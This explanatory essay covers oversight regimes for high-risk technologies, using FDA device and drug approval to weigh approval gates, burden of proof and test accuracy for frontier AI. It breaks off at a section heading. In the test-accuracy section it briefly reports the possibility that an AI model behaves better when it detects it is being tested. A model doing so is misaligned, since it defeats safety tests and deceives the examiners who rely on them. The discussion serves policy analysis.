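# Choosing and scoring oversight regimes for new technologies with severe, uncertain risks

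## What an oversight regime does, and what makes a technology hard to oversee

An oversight regime consists of the rules for a technology and the people, powers and procedures that check whether the rules are followed and enforce them. Lifts, medicines, pesticides, aircraft and nuclear reactors all have one, and these regimes differ widely. A furniture maker can generally sell a new chair without prior approval and is held responsible later if it collapses, whereas a drug maker must first submit trial results to a regulator and wait for a decision. Governments are now working out which arrangement suits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To do that, they need to know what a regime does and why some technologies are hard to oversee.

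Definitions of "regulation", "oversight" and "regime" vary. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from a British research body, uses "regulation" for legally binding rules and "oversight" for monitoring and enforcing compliance with them. A regime contains both. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and machine learning*, define a regime by the problem it addresses rather than by an agency, so it includes all the interrelated actors who keep working on one set of problems over time. These can include insurers and auditors. They can also include the supervised companies, since regimes often require corporations to run the first line of controls themselves, as Hood and Rothstein (2001) point out in *Risk regulation under pressure*.

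### The three tasks

Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, in *The Government of Risk* (2001), studied nine British regimes to find out why governments regulate some risks aggressively and others only modestly. The regimes covered risks as different as dangerous dogs, radon gas in homes and pesticide residues in drinking water. They divided each regime into three tasks, which Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) lists as setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. Hood, Rothstein and colleagues had earlier called these tasks "director", "detector" and "effector" in *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (1999). A heating system does the same three tasks with a dial that sets the temperature, a thermometer that reads the room and a boiler that responds, and if one of them fails the other two are no use.

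Britain once had no effective way to gather information on released child sex offenders. Criminal law set the standard and the punishment, but Hood and Rothstein found that the state had no duty to collect systematic information on where ex-offenders lived, and that police, probation officers and housing officials rarely shared what they had. The Sex Offenders Act of 1997 made the police record names and addresses. Once officials held this information, the public could blame them for failing to act on it, so agencies adopted written checklists for assessing each offender. Many of the officials Hood and Rothstein interviewed said these checklists also served as a defence if someone reoffended.

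The nine regimes followed no common pattern, even within one country. Hood and his co-authors trace the differences to the type of risk, public attitudes to it and the organised interests around it. Their book offers a way to analyse the parts of a regime, but it doesn't set out how to design a good one or which arrangement suits which technology.

### Before or after harm

Regulators can act before harm occurs (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Black and Murray find both routes in the history of disruptive technologies. Each technology passes from proven concept to prototype to commercial production. Some then need a licence or approval before anyone may use them commercially, while others go straight to market and are regulated later.

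Marconi demonstrated radio in 1896, and by 1906 governments were meeting in Berlin to regulate it, because the airwaves had room for only a limited number of stations. The telephone business did not face the same scarcity, and Congress first regulated it in 1910, when Americans were making 391 daily calls per 1,000 people, up from 37 in 1895. Black and Murray argue that since the deregulation of the 1980s, states have stepped in early mainly for safety, where a technology carries risks of "deep regret", such as risks to life.

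They see the internet as a warning. Governments left it to the market and dealt with harms piecemeal, and by about 2010 a few platforms were in effect setting the rules. This is a narrative drawn from a handful of technologies, and nobody can say how a licensed internet would have turned out. But it does show that waiting has a drawback, since the firms a late regulator must deal with have had years to entrench themselves.

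Oversight regimes differ in six features. The first is the timing of review, which can come before a product's release, after it, or both. The burden of proof falls either on the developer to show safety or on the regulator to show danger. The independence of examiners depends on whether the developer checks its own work, picks and pays a contractor, or is examined by a body with no ties to it. Examiners' access to information ranges from a published summary to the raw data and the product itself. Sanctions are all the penalties for unsafe conduct, from lost customers to fines, bans and prison. Monitoring and revision mean watching the product in use and changing the rules when experience contradicts them.

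The features serve the three tasks unevenly. Four of them (timing, burden of proof, independence and access) mostly determine how good a regime's information is. Sanctions change behaviour, and revision keeps the standards current.

### Four traits that defeat a simple regime

Under the simplest regime, regulators let a product go on sale, count the accidents and write a rule against whatever caused them. This works tolerably well for ladders because investigators can find the fault, there are accidents to count, society can bear those accidents while it learns, and people roughly agree on how to measure the danger. Complexity, novelty, severity and uncertainty each remove one of these conditions, in that order.

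Complexity is the degree to which a system's behaviour depends on interactions among its parts rather than on the individual parts. It hides faults because an inspector can pass every component and still miss a failure that appears only when several of them interact under unusual conditions. The "black box" problem that Black and Murray describe in AI is an extreme case, in which engineers can observe an algorithmic system's inputs and outputs but do not understand the operations in between very well. It is also hard to write a rule to prevent an accident when nobody can identify what causes it.

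Novelty means the lack of a record, with few units, few years of use and no settled practice for making the technology safely. Even an accident-free early record is limited evidence of safety. Suppose each use of a product carries an unknown chance *p* of a serious accident, and *n* independent uses have passed without one. The probability of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 3,000 uses without an accident rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, accident rates above about one in 1,000, but not lower rates. At a true rate of one in 10,000, those 3,000 uses would probably produce no accident, yet a hundred million uses would produce about 10,000 on average. This calculation also assumes that later uses resemble the early ones.

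Severity is the size of the worst harm that could plausibly follow, counting how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Trial and error relies on averaging across attempts, since the losses on some provide knowledge that improves others. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) thought that a sensible person would hardly ever treat a gamble as wholly isolated from others, except when it staked their whole fortune or their life. A society is in the same position when it could not survive or reverse an error, because it cannot rely on later attempts to make up for the loss.

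When a technology's risks are uncertain, nobody has well-founded probabilities for the harms, so an oversight regime lacks an agreed measure. A speed limit is enforceable because speedometers exist, and defensible because crash records tie speed to deaths. Without such records, the regulator and the firm can each produce a figure that the other can't refute. Uncertainty often accompanies novelty but can outlast it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of hazards between 1896 and 2000, dates the uncertainty over antibiotics in animal feed from 1969 and reports that it was still unresolved some thirty years later, when the practice was no longer new.

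Severity and uncertainty make a technology hardest to oversee when they occur together, and international law specifically addresses that combination. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. According to *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016), more states have accepted that wording than any other version of the precautionary principle.

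### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Knight gave "risk" and "uncertainty" the meanings that specialists still use. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. Under uncertainty they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. The example of risk in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* comes from the champagne trade. A nearly constant share of bottles bursts in the cellar, so the maker treats the loss as a fixed cost and adds it to the price. Fire insurance applies the same principle to buildings by pooling many owners.

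Andy Stirling, in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, sorts cases into four conditions by whether assessors can define the possible outcomes and whether they have any basis for probabilities. Conventional risk assessment needs both, because it multiplies each possible harm *h* by its probability *p* and adds up the results, Σ*pᵢhᵢ*. In the other three conditions, assessors lack the probabilities, the defined outcomes, or both, so they can't calculate that sum.

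- Risk: the assessor can fill in every term, as with the champagne bottles.
- Uncertainty: the harms are on the list but the probabilities are missing. People knew that antibiotics in animal feed could breed resistance in human infections, and could not say how likely this was.
- Ambiguity: the parties disagree about what belongs in *h*. One assessor of a genetically modified crop counts toxicity to those who eat it, another counts damage to wild plants, and a third counts farmers' dependence on a seed company. All three can calculate correctly and reach different verdicts.
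- Ignorance: whole terms are absent and nobody knows it. Before 1974, no assessment of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, would have had a line for the ozone layer.

A technology can move between these conditions. The European Environment Agency classifies asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, as a case of ignorance before 1959 and of known risk from 1965. A regime built for one condition can therefore be operating under another within a few years.

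The philosopher Dominic Roser doubts that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters in practice. As the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises his argument, policymakers almost always have some subjective probability, and they should use even a poorly supported one if it is the best available. Knight himself conceded part of this, writing that the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to how a person acts when facing one isolated decision. Stirling objects in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that, because numbers are easy to produce, people apply the term "uncertainty" too broadly, including to cases where probabilities do give a definite answer, and so overlook the cases where they do not.

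Roser seems right about private bets. But a regulator has to defend its estimate to firms, courts and a public who may have quite different ones, and if that estimate is only a subjective probability, they have no reason to accept it. Roser himself thinks we should keep precautionary intuitions even where probabilities exist, so the disagreement affects policy less than his thesis suggests.

### Where a risk originates and where it proliferates

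Oversight can prevent harm only between a risk's point of origin and its point of proliferation. A risk originates when someone creates the capacity for harm, for instance when a laboratory first makes a compound, and there is nothing to examine before then. It proliferates when it spreads beyond anyone's power to recall it. An examiner may still learn a great deal after that, but can no longer stop the harm.

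Drug trials use this interval deliberately. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered multiple organ failure after a first dose of TGN1412, an antibody that had looked safe in animals. The molecule was dangerous from the start, but it harmed only six people because only six had received it. Chlorofluorocarbons went through no such check, and they were already in the atmosphere by the time chemists understood the problem.

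Networks shorten the interval between a risk's origin and its spread. The risk-governance centre IRGC (2018) cites work by Jonathan Wiener on how pandemics, financial crises and cyberattacks now travel faster and further across global connections. Software can spread without a physical supply chain. For foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other firms build products, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends an approval gate before market release, which it calls "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate". It also recommends that developers notify regulators of large training runs, which take place much closer to the origin of the risk.

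However, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can still withdraw it after release. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, anyone may keep a copy. A theft or leak can have the same effect before release, in which case a check at release would come too late.

### A lift, a drug and an AI model

| Trait | Passenger lift | New drug | Frontier AI model |
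|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Low. Engineers can test cables, brakes and doors one by one. | High. Chemists cannot read the body's response off the molecule. | High. Engineers see inputs and outputs but understand little of what lies between. |
| Novelty | Low. Lifts have more than a century of use behind them. | High for the molecule, low for the method of testing it. | High. Developers have no established practice for safe development. |
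| Severity | Usually limited to the people in or near one lift. | Potentially thousands of patients, though stopping sales limits further harm. | Disputed. Estimates run from individual errors to harm across whole economies. |
| Uncertainty | Low. Accident records are long and the outcomes familiar. | High before trials, much lower after them. | High. Risk models are poor or missing. |

The lift needs little more than a technical standard and a periodic inspection. The drug is at first almost as hard to oversee as the AI model, but it can be tested in a trial. Developer and regulator agree in advance on the outcomes to measure, then give the drug to a group of similar patients. These patients provide the group of instances that Knight said was missing under uncertainty, so the trial turns part of the uncertainty into measurable risk. A general-purpose model is hard to test this way because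 it has no single use that would determine which outcomes to measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes the same limit in American device approval, which mostly assesses safety in narrow contexts.

Severity is the most contested entry in the AI column. The Institute judged foundation models at least as complex as the highest-risk class of medical devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It based this on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, not a count of injuries, and conceded that the exact risks were not yet clear. Those on the other side expect the market to regulate AI, or would deal with harms one at a time. Black and Murray think this repeats the mistake made with the internet of treating a systemic risk as a set of individual ones. Their analogy is a reason to watch for system-wide effects, but it can't establish how large those effects will be.

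How new AI's problems are is also debatable. Discrimination and misinformation are old problems, as the Institute says, and regulators have experience with both. The newer features are a model's generality, the sudden jumps in its abilities and the dependence of many products on one system. An agency that polices biased hiring therefore has precedents that an agency guarding against AI-assisted biological weapons lacks.

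Despite its complexity, AI is easier to examine than medicine in one respect, because a developer can run the same model millions of times without injuring a patient, which no drug tester can do. But the 3/*n* bound covers only uses that resemble the tests, and the public will use a general-purpose model in ways its testers never tried.

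## Approval before release and the burden of proof

Tests protect the public only if someone can keep a product off the market when it fails or has not been tested. An approval gate gives a regulator this power. The developer must supply evidence of safety and may not sell the product until the regulator accepts that evidence. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" are named after the best-known example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices.

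### How a high-risk medical device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into three classes. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, a Class III device sustains life, is substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The agency has rules for all devices and extra rules for particular types, but it considers these too weak to make a Class III device safe, so it requires individual approval for each one.

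A new type of device starts in Class III automatically, as the FDA noted in a 2021 order, even if it looks harmless. Its maker can request a lower class by showing that the ordinary rules are enough to control the risk. If the agency declines, the device stays in Class III and the maker may not sell it, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. A maker whose device closely resembles one already on sale need only show that the two are substantially equivalent.

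The Ada Lovelace Institute illustrates the later steps with an imaginary Class III product, software that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to draw blood. Before running a trial, its developer would want to know what the trial must show. Under FDA guidance (2001), developers can ask for a meeting at which the agency decides what type of evidence it will need, for example whether the trial must have a randomised control group. At another meeting, the developer and the agency can agree on the protocol, including the number of patients, the outcomes to measure and the results that will count as success or failure.

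The FDA puts these agreements in writing and is bound by them. It can depart from an agreed protocol only with the developer's consent or if a substantial scientific issue about safety or effectiveness comes up, and the agreement lapses if the developer significantly changes the device or the plan. Fixing the protocol prevents the developer from choosing whichever outcome looks best after seeing the data and the agency from quietly imposing stricter requirements.

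Trials also need approval before they begin, because the trial itself can hurt people. The FDA's *IDE Approval Process* requires approval from both the agency and a hospital's ethics board for a study of a device such as a pacemaker, but only from the board for a study of most daily-wear contact lenses. The agency may refuse if the study is scientifically unsound, or if neither the expected benefit to the subjects nor the knowledge to be gained outweighs the risk to them. The default favours the developer, because a study with ethics approval may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects.

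The trial then compares the device with no treatment, a placebo, an existing treatment or the recorded history of similar patients. According to the FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies*, the device must be standardised in design and performance, and the agency gives no weight to isolated case reports or unsupported opinions. In the Institute's example, 15 clinics try the blood-drawing software on 50 patients each, aim for 98 per cent accuracy and report no significant adverse events. By the 3/*n* rule, a trial of 750 patients without a serious accident rules out accident rates above about one in 250. That is reassuring for a single clinic, but a country that draws blood millions of times a year could still have thousands of serious accidents, which is one reason the FDA keeps monitoring devices after approval.

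The FDA's *PMA Review Process* describes four steps in the review. Staff first have 45 days to check whether the application is complete enough to examine. Specialists then study the evidence, while inspectors may visit the factory and audit the trial records. For the first device of its kind, an outside panel of experts generally holds a public meeting and makes a recommendation, which the agency may reject. Finally, the FDA makes its decision, for which FDA slides on the process give a target of 180 days, or 320 days if there is a panel.

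The agency can approve the device, send a letter listing what it still needs, send a letter explaining why it can't approve the device as things stand, or issue a formal denial. Approval often comes with conditions, such as training for the doctors who will use the device or a further study after launch.

| Device | What the maker must show before sale | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Closely resembles one already on sale | That the two are substantially equivalent | FDA staff, or an accredited outside reviewer for some devices |
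| New type, low or moderate risk | That ordinary rules are enough to control the risk | FDA staff |
| High risk, familiar type | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | FDA staff |
| High risk, first of its kind | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | FDA staff and usually an outside panel |

The agency therefore reviews riskier and more novel products more thoroughly. Once its staff understand the main safety issues for a type of device and know how to address them, later applications usually skip the panel. Most products never face the full procedure. The Institute reports that only about 2 per cent of stand-alone medical software falls in Class III.

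### What changes when the developer must prove safety

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. An untested product stays off the market if the developer must prove it safe, but if the regulator must prove it dangerous, the product goes on sale and stays there until someone gathers enough evidence against it.

American drug law shifted the burden of proof to companies after a disaster. Under a 1906 law, federal officials could remove a drug only once it was on sale. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a toxic solvent that nobody had tested, killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law barred companies from marketing a new drug until they had applied to the FDA with proof of its safety. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required proof that drugs work.

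The burden of proof also affects what companies investigate. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), based on a workshop of FDA and AI specialists, draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. According to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), companies run more tests than they otherwise would because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than they would need to convince themselves. Companies also have a reason to be candid, because they expect to bring more products to the same agency later and a reputation for candour may win those products faster approval.

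None of this applies if the regulator has to find the faults itself. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, some developers agreed to give it early access to their models. Connor Dunlop, who co-wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, pointed out in an interview in *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023) that this left the burden of proof on the government's examiners. A developer that had to convince them would have a reason to volunteer what it knew.

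The FDA's standard for approving a device is "reasonable assurance", which means that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended. Developers don't have to prove that a device has no dangers, which would be impossible, but gaps in the evidence count against them. The FDA may deny approval without showing that the device is dangerous if the developer refuses an inspection, or if a laboratory broke the rules for an essential safety study.

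### When a test makes release worthwhile

Whether requiring approval before release does any good depends on the quality of the test used. Suppose that 2 per cent of products of one type have a severe flaw. Once released, a flawed product does harm of 100 and a sound one brings a benefit of 1, while a product kept off the market does neither. Releasing 1,000 untested products, of which 980 are sound and 20 are flawed, yields 980 − (20 × 100) = −1,020. Without a test, the regulator should therefore hold them all back, even though each one is very probably sound.

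A test that catches 90 per cent of the flawed products and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the sound ones would pass 882 sound products and 2 flawed ones out of the 1,000. Releasing those yields a net benefit of 882 − 200 = 682 units. Wrongly failing sound products loses 98 units of benefit, far less than the 1,800 units of harm the test avoids.

If a test catches only half the flawed products, 10 of them pass along with the 882 sound ones. Releasing them all yields 882 − 1,000 = −118, so the regulator should refuse even the products that passed. The test then has no value, because the regulator should refuse every product whatever the result.

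| Share of flaws caught | Sound products released | Flawed products released | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 980 | 20 | −1,020 |
| 50% | 882 | 10 | −118 |
| 90% | 882 | 2 | +682 |

In general, let *p* be the chance of a flaw, *c* the share of flaws that the test catches, *f* the share of sound products that it wrongly fails, *B* the benefit and *H* the harm. Release after a pass is worthwhile if

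(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* > *p*(1 − *c*)*H*.

With the numbers above, the test must catch at least 56 per cent of flaws. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the test must catch almost 96 per cent, so the 90 per cent test is no longer good enough. More severe harms therefore require better tests as well as more caution.

The regulator also needs to know what share of flaws the test catches. If the developer says 90 per cent and a critic says 50 per cent, they should reach opposite decisions about the same passing product. The critic has no reason to accept a compromise figure of 70 per cent, which would make release worthwhile. A better method is to plant known flaws and count how many the test finds, but this takes a lot of flaws. If the test finds nine out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent, which still includes values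 too low to justify release.

Planted flaws must also resemble real ones. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that an AI model will behave better when it detects signs of testing than it does in ordinary use. A test could then miss many more flaws than examiners would expect from its record.

Requiring approval before release is worth little when the regulator doesn't know how accurate the safety test is. A regulator who distrusts the test will refuse everything, which amounts to a ban, while one who trusts it too much will approve harmful products. Approval therefore has to include measuring the test's accuracy as well as running the test.

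### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Besides releasing a product now or never releasing it, a regulator can often wait and learn more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) examined this choice for the development of a natural area. A government that preserves a canyon this year can still build a dam there next year, but once it has built the dam, it can't get the canyon back. They showed that even a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible step to account for the options it destroys.

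Similarly, a product that nobody can recall can be worth releasing now and still be worth holding for a year. If it passes the 90 per cent test, the chance of a flaw is 2 in 884, or 0.23 per cent, and releasing it is worth about 0.77 on average. Suppose that another year of research would reveal any flaw with certainty, and that waiting that long reduces the benefit by a tenth. Waiting is then worth 0.998 × 0.9, or about 0.90. In this example, waiting is better as long as it reduces the benefit by less than about 23 per cent.

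This advantage depends on the harm being irreversible and on the research yielding new information. If the regulator could recall the product before it did any damage, it might as well allow the release and learn from the product's use. If the extra year yielded no new information, waiting would only reduce the 0.77 to 0.69. The second case is a problem for new technologies because some of their faults appear only in use. A small release that the developer can still withdraw may then reveal more about these faults than further delay.

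Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports caution only where release rules out more future options than waiting does.

### The dispute over precaution

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a different reason for caution, based on the size of the worst outcomes. Suppose that a harm of 100 has a probability of 1 in 100, and that each tenfold larger harm is ten times less likely. Each step up then adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as the assessor includes larger harms. Statisticians call this pattern a fat tail. If each tenfold larger harm were instead a hundred times less likely, the total would stay below 1.12.

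In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that people have seen too few extreme events to rule out a fat tail. If a fat tail is possible and people care a great deal about avoiding ruin, the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends mainly on how bad the analyst allows the worst case to be. A regulator who omits extreme outcomes because they are unlikely may therefore omit most of the expected loss.

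William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions, including strong assumptions about how people value outcomes close to extinction. Arguing from unlimited losses also creates a practical problem, because it would support almost any restriction on almost any technology for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, say that a horrific imagined outcome doesn't by itself justify the most restrictive response, and that regulators must also consider how people would react as the danger developed.

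In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm until someone has proved it safe, is incoherent because it forbids every option. For example, a regulator may cause deaths whether it approves a drug or refuses it. The principle seems to give guidance only because its users pay attention to some risks and neglect others. Sunstein does not object to weak versions, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, and he accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

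Defenders of precaution such as Stirling answer that it is a way of investigating, in which officials look at more options, consider more kinds of evidence and ask developers to justify their claims. They say it was never meant as a formula for deciding. Sunstein's objection does not apply to precaution understood this way, but this view leaves open what the regulator should do after the investigation.

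Supporters of precaution and critics such as Sunstein disagree less than they seem to. Requiring approval before release is precautionary in that it places the burden of proof on the developer, but the FDA's standard weighs benefits against risks, as Sunstein wants. His objection applies fully only to a regulator that ignores the harm that refusing approval can cause.

### What drug approval has cost

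Regulators have a reason to ignore the harm caused by delaying a drug. When an approved drug harms people, the victims are visible and the agency gets the blame, but few people ever learn that a drug still under review would have saved them. Economists have tried to measure the harm from delay.

Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities a year in the United States in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and concluded that the law accounted for essentially all the fall. He weighed this loss against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been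 useless, doctors would have stopped prescribing them as they gained experience, but he found little sign of this in sales figures. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug spending.

His critics dispute both halves of the calculation. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research also fell in Britain during the 1960s, before Britain required proof of efficacy. It fell much further in the United States, so they, like him, blamed regulation, but only for part of the decline. The use of sales figures is weaker still, because many patients get better whatever they take, and doctors can therefore go on prescribing a useless drug in good faith. Controlled trials exist because ordinary experience is a poor guide to whether a drug works.

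Thalidomide, the usual counterexample to Peltzman, supports requiring safety approval before release but provides little evidence about the efficacy requirement he was evaluating. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites an estimate that 20,000 children worldwide were born with deformities because of the drug. The FDA kept it off the American market under the safety rule of 1938.

It may be more useful to ask which products the FDA is too strict about than whether it is too strict overall. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that has no effect. Lowering that limit would let fewer ineffective drugs through but reject more effective ones. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat used data on the burden of different diseases to estimate the harm from each kind of error, then worked out which limit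 would do the least harm overall.

For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best limit was between about 24 and 28 per cent, roughly ten times the convention. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. By this reckoning, the conventional limit is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

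Supporters of strict trials can reply that the best limit on the chance of a useless drug passing its trial also depends on how many candidate drugs work. If one in ten works and trials detect 90 per cent of those, a limit of 2.5 per cent would mean that about a fifth of approved drugs were useless. With a limit of 25 per cent, about 70 per cent would be. Doctors would then have little reason to trust an approval, though patients with no other options might still accept those odds.

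These studies apply only partly to severe, uncertain risks. A bad drug hurts the people who take it, and the regulator can stop further sales. Isakov and her colleagues could also quantify both errors because health agencies have counted deaths and disabilities for decades. Their method still applies, since it is the release calculation with better data. It implies a stricter standard where a mistake could be very large.

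### The conditions that approval depends on

Drug approval works as well as it does because of circumstances that other technologies may lack. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. A law that requires tests but gives nobody a veto doesn't meet this definition. They place the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, in that category. It made some developers report their test results to the government.

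They then set out what the FDA's version takes for granted:

- An identifiable product: a molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy.
- Identifiable companies: drug development is expensive and depends on patents, so regulators know who is doing it.
- Known ways to measure risk: toxicologists have studied liver damage for decades, and know how to look for it and how to estimate its probability.
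- Visible testing: companies register trials, and hospitals, ethics boards and statisticians take part in them.
- Visible development: it is hard to sell an unapproved medicine on any scale, partly because insurers won't pay for it.
- A supportive industry: the number of companies is manageable, and doctors and other professionals help to enforce the rules.

Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Its leading developers are well known. But anyone with access to a model's weights can change its behaviour by training it further, and a developer can extend its abilities by connecting it to other software. It isn't clear when the result counts as a new product that needs new approval. An incident with one version may also be weak evidence about another. And someone could steal and use a model that never reached the market, whereas a failed drug usually does no harm in storage.

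Carpenter and Ezell worry most about measurement. Examiners often look for dangers in AI by red-teaming, which means attacking a model as an adversary would to expose its faults, but they can only try attacks they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that officials ran on American mortgage companies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests didn't include a steep enough fall in house prices, even though the officials had far better information than AI examiners do. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter.

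Enforcement is the other main obstacle they see. A developer might train a model in secret or move to a country with weaker rules. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need huge data centres, but methods that need less computing power could make training harder to detect. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging about relocation, since European regulators once had weaker standards than the FDA but moved towards the American ones over time.

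Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The FDA started with weak powers in 1906 and took decades to build its methods, and they suggest that lighter rules such as registration and reporting could teach AI regulators what they need to know. They admit that the most severe risks could materialise before regulators have learned enough. Merlin Stein, Dunlop's co-author, made the same point to Hendrix when arguing for haste, saying that AI regulators don't have the hundred years that the FDA had to develop.

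That reply is persuasive about building capacity early, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. If an approval requirement takes effect before anyone can measure whether its tests are met, the regulator is in the same position as the one with the 50 per cent test. Notification, access and research into testing can start sooner and would make a later approval requirement more useful.

### Gates for models or for applications

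Even supporters of approval disagree about whether a regulator should approve foundation models or the applications that companies build on them. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review suits applications better. The maker of a hiring tool or a diagnostic aid claims that the product does a particular job, so the regulator can settle on outcomes to measure and check whether the product is safe and useful. But nobody can list all the uses of a foundation model in advance, and its developer seldom makes claims specific enough to test. For foundation models, the Institute would at least require documentation, including a record of the training data, and it suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle systemic risk.

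The Ada Lovelace Institute wants one approval requirement for the base model and a second for high-risk applications. It argues that a single fault in a model can spread to every product built on it. Application makers are also poorly placed to find such faults because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, they often have less expertise and money than the model's developer and can't see its confidential information.

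Whether regulators should require approval for the model or for the application depends on the danger. Unfair hiring decisions are better checked in the application, because the harm arises from a particular use and the regulator can measure it there. Help with a biological weapon has to be checked in the model, because the ability is there before anyone builds a product on it, and a person who wants such help won't ask for approval. AI Now's objection is weaker in this case because examiners can test for a specific dangerous ability without listing every possible use, although they still need to know how often their test would miss it.

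### Delay, competition and free speech

The idea of an FDA for AI returned to American politics in 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was considering letting companies release advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon appeared to back away from the remark. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in the newsletter Out of Control, reported this exchange and argued against the idea.

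The newsletter's main objection to approval before release is that it causes delay. The FDA approved propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker, three years after Europe did, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The newsletter cites estimates that the delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months. It also argues that holding back a general-purpose model would delay progress throughout the economy.

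Comparing the 10 to 15 years a drug takes with the months an AI model lasts overstates the problem, because those years run from the drug's discovery to its registration and include all the laboratory work and trials. The FDA's target for reviewing a device is 180 days, and AI examiners can run their tests much faster than doctors can follow patients. Even so, 180 days would use up 40 to 60 per cent of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months, so an AI regulator would need a much shorter deadline.

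Dunlop replied to Hendrix that a slower rollout, with early access for researchers, is better than experimenting on the public when a mistake is hard to reverse. This access would preserve some of the benefits during a review. Out of Control itself supports early access for people who defend computer systems against attack.

The newsletter also predicts that approval would favour big companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays better than start-ups, universities and open-source developers. AI Now, which supports stronger regulation, agrees that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition among drug companies. Stein and Dunlop replied that small companies already face a higher barrier than paperwork, because a large training run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They added that regulators can help small applicants, as the European Medicines Agency does through a special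 office and possibly lower fees. Stein cited an estimate that complying with the European Union's rules for the riskiest models would cost less than 2 per cent, but those rules are less demanding than FDA-style approval, so the figure probably understates what such approval would cost.

The last objection is constitutional. AI models produce text and images, and American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. Out of Control argues that a licence for "speech-generating tools" looks much like a prior restraint. It favours voluntary testing, shared standards and a quick response to specific threats instead. AI Now criticises voluntary red-teaming because companies choose the tests and measures themselves, and the public has to trust them.

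AI Now suggests requiring approval before a product is sold. The FDA's drug rules apply to marketing, which consists largely of what a company says, so a rule about sales would be further from regulating speech and might survive a legal challenge more easily. But a developer who publishes a model's weights for free sells nothing and so would not need approval, even though the release cannot be undone.

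## Who examines the technology, and what they may see

How well an approval requirement works depends on the evidence that reaches the regulator, and the people who gather and check that evidence have their own interests. In the FDA's system, the maker runs the trials and agency staff examine the results. Other regimes leave the whole examination to the maker or to an inspector the maker hires. The choice of examiner affects both what the examination can uncover and which results the examiner would prefer.

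### Four kinds of examiner

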